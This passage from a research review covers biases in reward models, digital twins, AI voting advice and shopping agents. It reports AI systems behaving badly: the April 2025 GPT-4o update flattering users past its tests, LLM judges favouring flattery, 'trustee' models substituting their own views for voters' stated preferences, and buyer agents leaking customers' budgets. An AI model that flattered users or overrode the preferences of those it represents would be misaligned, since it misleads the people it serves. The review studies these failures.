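Elle also tested whether a developer could correct the mismatch by telling the model whose opinions to reflect. She added one of three things to the prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question with a group member's answer. The effects were small, between 0.06 and 0.15 out of a maximum of 1, and the models mostly matched a group's opinions better without the added text.

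In tests for stereotypes, the seven models showed no common direction of bias, but all did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. One model never chose "unknown", even when the text gave too little information to answer. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the results are from an older generation of models.

### Values inherited from the base model

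Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and training it further on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, to see what they retained from those language models.

Researchers had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

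To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two categories. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friends", concern relationships. They used 54 versions of the question, half positive, like the one above, and half negative, such as one about the worst thing ever. On the positive versions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On the negative versions both differences reversed, as one would expect if Llama-based models favour agency and Gemma-based models favour communion. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based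 models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The base models differed in the same way before any training on preferences. Llama was more likely than Gemma to produce agency words in reply to the positive questions, and less likely to produce communion words. The reverse was true for the negative questions.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing after the first third of training. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even after 100,000 comparisons, reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from those built on the other two bases.

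The training method may also matter. Another team used more than 630,000 comparisons and a technique that preserves the base model's ability to write text, but there was still a large gap between its Llama and Gemma versions. The technique may also have preserved the values inherited from the base model, although nobody has tested this separately.

This is the clearest evidence that the base model is a source of bias, because the annotators' choices and the training settings were the same for both. The main weakness is that the test uses single words. Two models that disagree on whether "Freedom" or "Love" is the better one-word answer may still prefer the same advice about whether to move away from one's parents. The researchers cite earlier work in which longer answers showed similar patterns, but they call that evidence preliminary.

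### From annotators' choices to videos

Researchers can trace a bias from annotators to the finished product in image and video generators, because anyone can count who appears in the pictures. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in three steps in *From Preferences to Prejudice*.

The study began with two public datasets, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, in which people had chosen the better of two images. Some pairs showed a man in one image and a woman in the other, doing the same activity, such as baking or reading. In these pairs, HPDv2 annotators more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities, while Pick-a-Pic annotators more often chose the woman for 11 of 18. Annotators may have chosen some images for their sharpness or colour, so the counts alone don't prove that they cared about gender.

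The researchers next compared reward models trained on these datasets with CLIP, the model they were all built on. They generated images of men and women doing the same things, and used each model to score the images against a description that said only "person". CLIP scored women 0.07 standard deviations higher than men. HPSv2.0, trained on the first dataset, scored men 0.60 higher, and PickScore, trained on the second, scored women 0.12 higher. Each reward model had therefore moved from CLIP in the same direction as its annotators.

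Cai and colleagues tuned the same video generator with different reward models. The prompts named an ethnic group but not a gender, and three other AI models classified the people in the videos. The shares of men below are calculated from the paper's gender scores.

| Reward model used for tuning | Gender with the higher image scores | Share of videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
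| HPSv2.0 | Men, by 0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | Women, by 0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women, by 0.10 | 61% |

The generator and the tuning method stayed the same, so the choice of reward model must explain the differences between the tuned versions. But the sizes of the biases in the image test do not closely match the changes after tuning. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly in the image test, yet tuning with it reduced the share of men by 29 percentage points. Training may amplify a small bias in the scores, or the image test may have missed something that matters in videos.

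The researchers also built a reward model to favour women, using 2.94 million pairs of images in which the woman always won. Tuning the generator with it reduced the share of men from 90% to 65%, while tuning with a reward model that favoured men raised the share to 98%. Developers can therefore reduce a generator's bias by using a reward model with the opposite bias, but they have to know the original bias and choose a target.

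Tuning a video generator with any of the three public reward models did little to change the ethnic mix of the people it showed. The paper's figures imply that, when the prompt said only "person", 89% of the videos showed a White person before tuning and 87–93% did afterwards. The published ethnicity scores suggest larger changes, but each score seems to be measured against only the groups that appear in that generator's own videos, so the scores are hard to compare.

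Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found larger effects on race in *Bias at the End of the Score*, using a different method. They left the image generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the random noise it starts from to raise the reward model's score. The starting images showed people from particular groups, but the prompts mentioned no group, such as one for a photo of a doctor at a hospital. After the adjustments, with ImageReward or HPS as the reward model, an automatic classifier applied the label "White" to more than 80% of the images that had initially shown Black people.

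Optimizing images to score higher on PickScore also made them more sexual. The share that a classifier flagged as unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men, even though the prompts described ordinary activities such as holding a phone. When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored images of people at work, the scores were correlated with the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics. They conclude that the models partly reward images for looking typical. An image of a male nurse could then score lower than one of a female nurse, even if it is just as sharp and fits the prompt just as well.

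### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Biases about style affect everyone who uses a chatbot. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five of them: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model add one of these features to an answer, for example by turning "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because rewriting can accidentally change other things, they then had the model rewrite the result to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions.

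For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four open reward models, all trained on the same set of comparisons. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than random guessing.

The models' strongest preference was for structured answers, which they chose in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them in only about 13% of cases. The models chose longer answers only 60.1% of the time, but disagreed with people more often on those pairs. A preference is a bias only if it differs from what people want, so counting the models' choices alone isn't enough to identify one.

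The four reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, though the models and people often differed on which pairs they chose it in. Three commercial language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, so this preference could enter the training data of later models.

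### How much comes from the training data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same features in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the four reward models. When only one of two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4%, yet the models heavily overvalued jargon. On average across all five features, a feature's presence correlated positively with the models' choices (0.36) and slightly negatively with those of the people in the experiment (−0.12).

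The imbalance may have led the models to rely on jargon, which is easy to detect. If expert answers contain more of it, a model can predict many of the annotators' choices without evaluating whether the answers are right. But the researchers did not compare models trained on balanced and unbalanced data, so they can't say how much of the bias came from the data and how much from the base models.

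As a repair, they trained the reward models further on some ordinary comparisons and on counterfactual examples, which are altered versions of existing comparisons. To make these examples, they took pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature such as jargon and asked GPT-4o to add it to the answer that annotators had rejected. The chosen answer still wins in the new pair, so the training data contains many pairs in which the answer with jargon loses.

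The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not overvalued structure or flattery before, so training on examples in which responses with those features always lost made the models undervalue them. RewardBench scores hardly changed, which suggests that general quality held up but also means that the benchmark would not have revealed the improvement or the damage.

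The method works well for faults that people dislike in nearly every answer. For features that are sometimes useful, such as lists, a developer would need some examples in which the answer with the feature is the better one and some in which it is the worse one, in proportions that match people's judgements.

### The flattering update that passed its tests

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, shows how a bias towards flattery can get past a company's checks. In OpenAI's tests before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of the company's pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the evaluations and the user trial despite the testers' doubts,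 a decision it later called wrong.

The release finished on Friday 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, published on 2 May, it promised to test for flattery and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when user trials went well.

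The user trial had the same weakness as the reward signal. People who give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them will probably also prefer the flattering version in a trial, so the trial cannot catch the error in the reward signal. The testers who felt uneasy were judging the answers by a different standard. Comparing pairs of answers that differ only in flattery would have given the company another check.

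Because the update combined several changes, the case does not show which part of the process was at fault. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Earlier studies of other chatbots found that some forms of flattery grow stronger after training on preferences, but most only observed the change, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). It was often unclear whether the change came from the reward model, the algorithm that optimises the chatbot against it, or both.

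Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time, as Christian and colleagues did with the base model and Cai and colleagues with the reward model, but this requires access to each component. All the reward models in these studies are open, though some of their data is undisclosed, such as the annotators' choices behind HPSv2.1. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested commercial models as judges, and the results may not match those of the reward models that trained them. OpenAI's two accounts describe the kinds of signal it used but give no weights, scores or examples of the training data. An outsider can measure how much ChatGPT flatters people, but cannot tell from its answers whether annotators, the base model or the training method caused this.

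## How well do models of individuals predict them, and for whom do they fail?

Most digital twins are existing models prompted with information about the person they stand in for, with no new training. The simplest prompts contain only demographic facts, such as age, education, income and political party. More detailed prompts contain the person's answers to hundreds of survey questions or the transcript of a long interview.

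*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared these ingredients on 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours talking to an automated voice interviewer about their life and views, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same questions. The researchers withheld each test question from the twin and dropped questions that largely repeated the interview. They have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched a person's first answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

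| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

### What counts as a good score?

People matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so 72.8% is better than it looks. Researchers often divide one figure by the other, which here gives 92%. But by the same calculation, someone who knew nothing about the participants and always guessed the most common answer would score 75%. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between that guess and people's own consistency the twin covers:

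(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

The best twin covers about two-thirds of the distance, and the demographic twin covers about 5%.

For answers on a numerical scale, accuracy is usually 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Any method that stays close to the average scores well on this measure. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the twins from four earlier projects with a guess that ignores the individual, the average of other participants' answers to the same question. The average was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

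To test whether a twin captures how a person differs from others, researchers can subtract the average answer and look at what remains. Suppose people's average support for a tax is 60 out of 100 and Ana's is 80. A twin that answers 62 is only 18 points off, but it captures just 2 of the 20 points that separate her from the average. Some of these differences are passing moods, which no model could predict. In Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans, about 61% of the variation persisted when people answered again roughly four weeks later. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

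A company can use the average instead of a twin only after other people have been asked the question, whereas a twin can predict responses to a new one. Even so, the comparison suggests that most of these twins' accuracy came from capturing how people in general respond.

### Five distortions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people in Twin-2K-500 to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. They then ran the same studies on twins built with GPT-4.1 from each person's answers to more than 500 questions.

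The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. A language model given no information about the person scored 0.734, one given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Correlation measured how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers than others. It averaged 0.20, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.145 for the model given only demographic facts.

The long questionnaires therefore improved the twins' predictions of how people differ, but did not bring those predictions much closer to people's actual answers. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins' answers rank the two people correctly.

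Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted their human counterparts:

- They were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person (0.175 of the scale away, on average) than to the person's own (0.252).
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closest of all to those of the demographic twins, at a distance of 0.132.
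- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.
- They leaned towards certain opinions. Twins trusted other people more than their counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and objected less to algorithms in hiring.
- They were too rational and too well informed. Twins knew facts that people got wrong. They also showed a well-known bias towards default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic result was in their training data.

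Park and colleagues found that combining interviews and surveys reduced several of these distortions. The answers of twins built from demographics alone matched the person's 61% of the time, and matched those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. For twins built from both interviews and surveys, the figures were 73% and 64%. But the excess rationality remained. In the economic games, where money was at stake, none of these twins predicted people's choices better than the sample average did, even those built from detailed accounts of people's lives and opinions.

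Newer language models probably do not explain most of the difference between the two studies, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results. The overlap between the data used to build the twins and the test questions may matter more. In Park and colleagues' study, participants had stated the answers to about one in ten test questions in their interviews, which also gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also got good results with overlapping topics. They built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested them on 183 other questions from the same panel. The best correlation was 0.59, and the correlation rose as the twins received more of each person's answers. Peng and colleagues asked about new topics. The original questionnaires probably contained little relevant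 to these, since even a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 participants' answers to the question it was predicting stayed below a correlation of 0.29.

### Whose twins are worse?

A twin can be less accurate for one group because the model fits its members less well, or because they change their own answers more often. Park and colleagues could check this because every participant answered the questions twice. With demographic twins, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best and worst predicted education groups. With the twins built from the most data, it differed by 2.7 points, less than the 3.5-point difference in people's own consistency. The gap between political ideologies fell from 7.9 points to 5.2, the same as the gap in consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and twins built from interviews alone had a larger gap by race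 than demographic twins did.

Comparing demographic groups can also miss people who are unusual within their group. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as each person. The models did best for people who scored near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, they often gave answers close to average, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. A model of a very shy person, for example, might answer like someone only a little reserved. Because most people are not at the extremes, the average error can look small even when the models predict the most distinctive people badly.

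### Predicting votes on policies

Voting for a party means accepting its whole programme. Under "augmented democracy", each citizen would have a software agent that could vote on separate proposals or help the citizen do so. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes a test of such agents, first reported in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the demographics and choices of half the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices from demographics alone.

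The best model was right 77% of the time. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65–77% of choices between two proposals from the same programme, where the rule makes no prediction. But a model could do this partly by learning which proposals are popular with everyone, so the result does not prove that it captured individual preferences.

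All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without one. This was true even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers of people from each group. Gudiño-Rosero notes that Santurkar and colleagues found a contrary pattern in other language models, which best reproduced the opinions of young, low-income, politically moderate people who had not finished high school. Elle's reward models also matched less educated people best. These studies differ in country, models and task, and predicting one person's choice differs from matching a group's spread of opinions. Developers cannot infer from these studies which groups a new system will fail, so they have to test it on the people it will serve.

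### Asking Gemini how to vote

A voting adviser recommends a party rather than predicting a person's vote. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a voting adviser on 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. In a survey, they had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini had to recommend a party based on these answers.

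The researchers compared its advice with an "expert model", which uses political scientists' estimates of each party's positions. For every party it adds up

importance × distance between the voter's position and the party's

over the three issues, and recommends the party with the lowest total. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration, with an importance of 5, and at 6 on taxes, with an importance of 2. Leaving climate aside, a party at 10 and 3 gets 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11. A party at 7 and 6 gets 5 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 10, so it narrowly wins.

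Gemini and the expert model agreed for just under 70% of voters. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29%, while the expert model recommended it to 19–20%. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the expert model matched with other parties on the right. Just under 15% of respondents said they had voted for the AfD. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% for the expert model.

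Some respondents may have hidden a vote for the AfD, which would make the 15% too low. Atkinson and Saproza point out that this cannot explain the gap between Gemini and the expert model, because the expert model does not use reported votes. They suggest, without testing either idea, that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may rate the main centre-right party as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. The paper lists respondents' votes among the columns in the files prepared for Gemini, although it says elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If Gemini did receive the votes, they would more likely have lowered its AfD figure than raised it.

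The advice could still help many voters. It would have moved just over half of them to a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 12% to one further away. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. But three issues are a narrow basis for a vote. Someone who agrees with a party on immigration but rejects it because of its leaders' conduct would count as better off if they followed advice to vote for it.

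Ordinary users may not get such direct advice. Just before the 2026 US midterm elections, 160 people asked ChatGPT political questions from their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The results are preliminary, and two language models judged the slant. Chatbots also mostly avoided recommending a party before Spain's general election, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), with Grok and ChatGPT the most likely to express a preference. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.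 Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have recommended candidates to Americans and given them incorrect information about voting.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists call representatives delegates if they vote as their constituents wish, and trustees if they use their own judgement about what is good for their constituents. A delegate model is meant to follow a person's stated preferences. A trustee model is meant to follow something closer to the person's considered preferences, but it has to determine what those are.

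Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two using 100 imaginary American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. In the delegate condition, a language model predicted how each voter would vote on a proposal. In the trustee condition, it rated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter in the short and the long term, from 0 to 100. A formula then combined the ratings:

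value = α × short-term rating + (1 − α) × long-term rating

Suppose "yes" scores 40 for the short term and 80 for the long term, while "no" scores 60 and 50. If the short term has weight α and the long term has weight 1 − α, the vote changes from "no" to "yes" when α falls below 0.6. In another version, the model rated six consecutive five-year periods.

The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, with no voter in mind. These views were mostly liberal on contested subjects such as immigration and healthcare. When the models gave more weight to the long term, their votes moved closer to their own views. GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, and Claude Sonnet's did so 57% and 72% of the time. Averaged over four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

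The change was greatest for Republican voters, whose votes on contested subjects matched the models' views 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees. The figure fell slightly for Democrats, from 92% to 86%. By income, it rose from 54% to 76% for voters earning less than $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning more than $100,000.

Trustees also moved towards expert opinion on five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions. For Republican profiles, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed votes and respect for people's own views. But the models' own answers already matched the experts' on all five subjects, so the trustees' votes may only reflect those answers. Researchers could test this on subjects where a model's own answer differs from the experts'. Because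 the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether a trustee had served their interests or whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly.

### Should models speak for citizens?

Supporters argue that models make consultation cheap and could give people a say on far more issues than they have time to study. The Brazilian experiment offers some support. The preferences of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity among the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for another fifth of the group raised this to about 75%. When the initial sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions improved the result by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

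Peng and colleagues' results are less encouraging for measuring public opinion. The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, an error similar to that of a survey of ten random people. The twins were more useful for predicting which people would score higher than others, and did this about as well as a statistical model trained on some 180 people's real answers. They might therefore help a researcher plan a survey, but a small real survey would estimate the average better.

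It is also unclear whether twins predict people better on politics than on other subjects. Ahn and colleagues found that twins recovered about a quarter of people's stable, question-specific views on policy, but less than 1% of such views on other questions. In Peng and colleagues' studies, however, correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others.

Critics' most direct evidence is that the models predict some groups less accurately than others. If a model skews its predictions for Republican or low-income voters towards its own default answers, the error is systematic and would not cancel out even in a very large vote. Elections are also unequal, because some groups vote less, so a fair test would compare the models' errors with existing gaps in turnout, which none of these studies did.

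Critics also worry that people will stop taking part once a model can do it for them. None of these studies tested this by giving citizens a twin and observing whether they then voted or discussed politics less. Election results are some evidence of whether people want AI in government at all. Gudiño-Rosero reports that an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City, Japan, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. But replacing a politician is different from assisting a voter. A city could limit the risk of lower participation by using twins only to choose which questions to put to residents, then counting the residents' own answers.

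## What do software agents buy when they choose for someone?

If a shopping agent guesses someone's preferences wrong, it can immediately spend their money on that guess. OpenAI launched a payment wallet for ChatGPT's agent on 13 November 2026, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026). Two weeks later, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, according to a retail federation figure in NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), though some may only have wanted advice. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some retailers, including Amazon, block shopping agents.

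Most people keep their requests short. Someone who asks for "good wireless headphones" has not said how much more they would pay for slightly better ones. The agent still has to buy something, so the rest of the decision may depend on the model's tendencies or on how the shop arranges its page.

### One request, two purchases

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what influences an agent's choices. Each page shows eight products of the same kind in two rows of four. Between trials, the software randomly shuffles the products, changes their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attaches labels such as "Sponsored". The agent learns only that someone wants a good product of this kind and that it should judge what would suit a typical person. Because the changes are random, any consistent shift in the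 agent's choices must come from them.

The researchers summarised each model's choices with a score for every product:

score = a × rating − b × ln(price) + effects of position, labels, reviews and the product itself

The difference between two products' scores determines the probability of choosing one over the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The weights a and b were 8.30 and 1.61 for GPT-4.1, and 5.39 and 2.19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

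Suppose an agent must choose between two pairs of headphones that differ only in price and rating. One costs $50 and has 4.4 stars, and the other costs $100 and has 4.6 stars. With GPT-4.1, the extra 0.2 stars add 1.66 to the more expensive pair's score and the doubled price subtracts 1.12. This gives that pair a lead of 0.54, so GPT-4.1 would choose it about 63% of the time. With Gemini, the stars add 1.08 and the price subtracts 1.52, so it would choose the more expensive pair 39% of the time. Both pairs fit a request for "good wireless headphones", so it is impossible to tell from the request which purchase is the mistake.

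The shop can change the result without changing either product. If it puts the cheaper pair in the top row and the more expensive pair directly below, GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the more expensive pair falls from 63% to 38%. The published weights imply these figures, but nobody tested this exact comparison.

### Top rows, labels and model updates

The table converts several effects into equivalent price changes. A figure of +91% means a seller could raise the price by 91% after the change and keep the same chance of a sale.

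| Change to a listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the second row to the top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gains the shop's "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Gains 0.1 stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

An "Overall Pick" label raises the selection rate of a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowers it to 8–9%. The labels were assigned at random, so they carried no information about quality. In a real shop an endorsement may be informative, but an agent that responds to it this strongly gives the shop a lot of influence over what people buy.

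The best position also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, while Gemini favoured the third. A shop therefore cannot remove the effect for every agent by reordering its products once.

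A model update can change what people buy even if the shop and its customers stay the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version, the office lamp and the toilet paper chosen most often both changed, and a Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The preview had a slight bias against the top row, while the finished version favoured it.

Sellers can exploit these tendencies. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's description in each category, using only true features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no detectable effect, but one raised a mouse pad's share by 22 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was also the buyer. The same rewrite raised the share by about 5 points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer and had no reliable effect with Gemini.

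All these figures are for models from 2025. In their latest revision (December 2025), Allouah and colleagues report that agents have become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but strong position effects remain. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, extends the tests to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The labels still affected choices in the same directions, and the effects of position still differed between models.

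### Are agents easier to sway than people?

ACES had no human shoppers for comparison. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 30 people on the same pairs of similar products. Each person made 50 choices. In some trials one product carried a nudge, a short message such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability that a product was chosen, for people and for four of the models.

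| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| o3 | 13 | 78 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The models differed most clearly from people in how they responded to ratings. Fourteen of the 17 models gave the higher-rated product an advantage of 34 to 81 points, compared with 5 among people. That does not make the models wrong, since many shoppers want the higher-rated product. But an average over 30 people can hide strong and opposite individual tastes, whereas one model applies much the same rule for all its customers.

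Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. Their nudge results only partly support this, because eight of the models responded more strongly than people did and nine responded less. Nudges had a much larger effect on the models when the two products had the same price and rating. GPT-5's response rose from 13 points to 53, but no people took that version of the test. The human sample was small, and its response to nudges was the only one that differed reliably from zero.

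Some nudges, such as a free second item, contain useful information, so a shopper may have good reason to respond to them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) included pairs of messages that state the same fact in different words. One product's listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The researchers raised the first product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. GPT-4o reached that point at a 22% higher price, while Llama-3.3-70B showed no preference for either wording.

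The same method measures the premium that models will accept for other sales claims. GPT-4o accepted about 13%, or roughly $17 on a $130 product, for a claim that the product was a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers, while Claude Sonnet accepted 2%. Amazon's Nova Micro still preferred the product at more than double the price, mainly because price had little effect on its choices. No model that engaged with the task accepted a premium above 2% for a warning that only a few were left. The researchers contrast this with studies of persuasion that describe scarcity as a powerful influence on people, but they did not test people themselves.

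Agents may be less biased by page position than people are. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with data on real shoppers. Agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of opening a listing by less. Unlike people, they tended to overlook listings in the middle. Position affected their final choices mainly when they ran with low reasoning effort, so two customers of the same company could get different purchases if one uses a cheaper setting.

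### What the agent gives away about its customer

A longer description of the customer gives a shopping agent more information to use, but it can also help the seller. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had one AI agent shop for headphones by talking to another that played the seller. Some buyer agents received a verbal description of the customer with no dollar amount, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive listening room. Others received only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret. A third agent then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

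The researchers wrote each description to suggest one of six maximum prices. The table shows the average estimates, including those from a version in which the descriptions contained no words about money.

| Intended maximum | Verbal description | Description without money words | Secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $171 | $185 |
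| $200 | $260 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $520 | $222 |

For every $100 increase in the intended maximum, the estimate rose by about $100 with verbal descriptions but only $21 with secret budgets. Alavi and Nozari call the cause role coherence, meaning that an agent asked to represent a certain kind of customer also shops like one. Deleting occupations, hobbies and other personal details from the conversations made little difference, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices were still informative.

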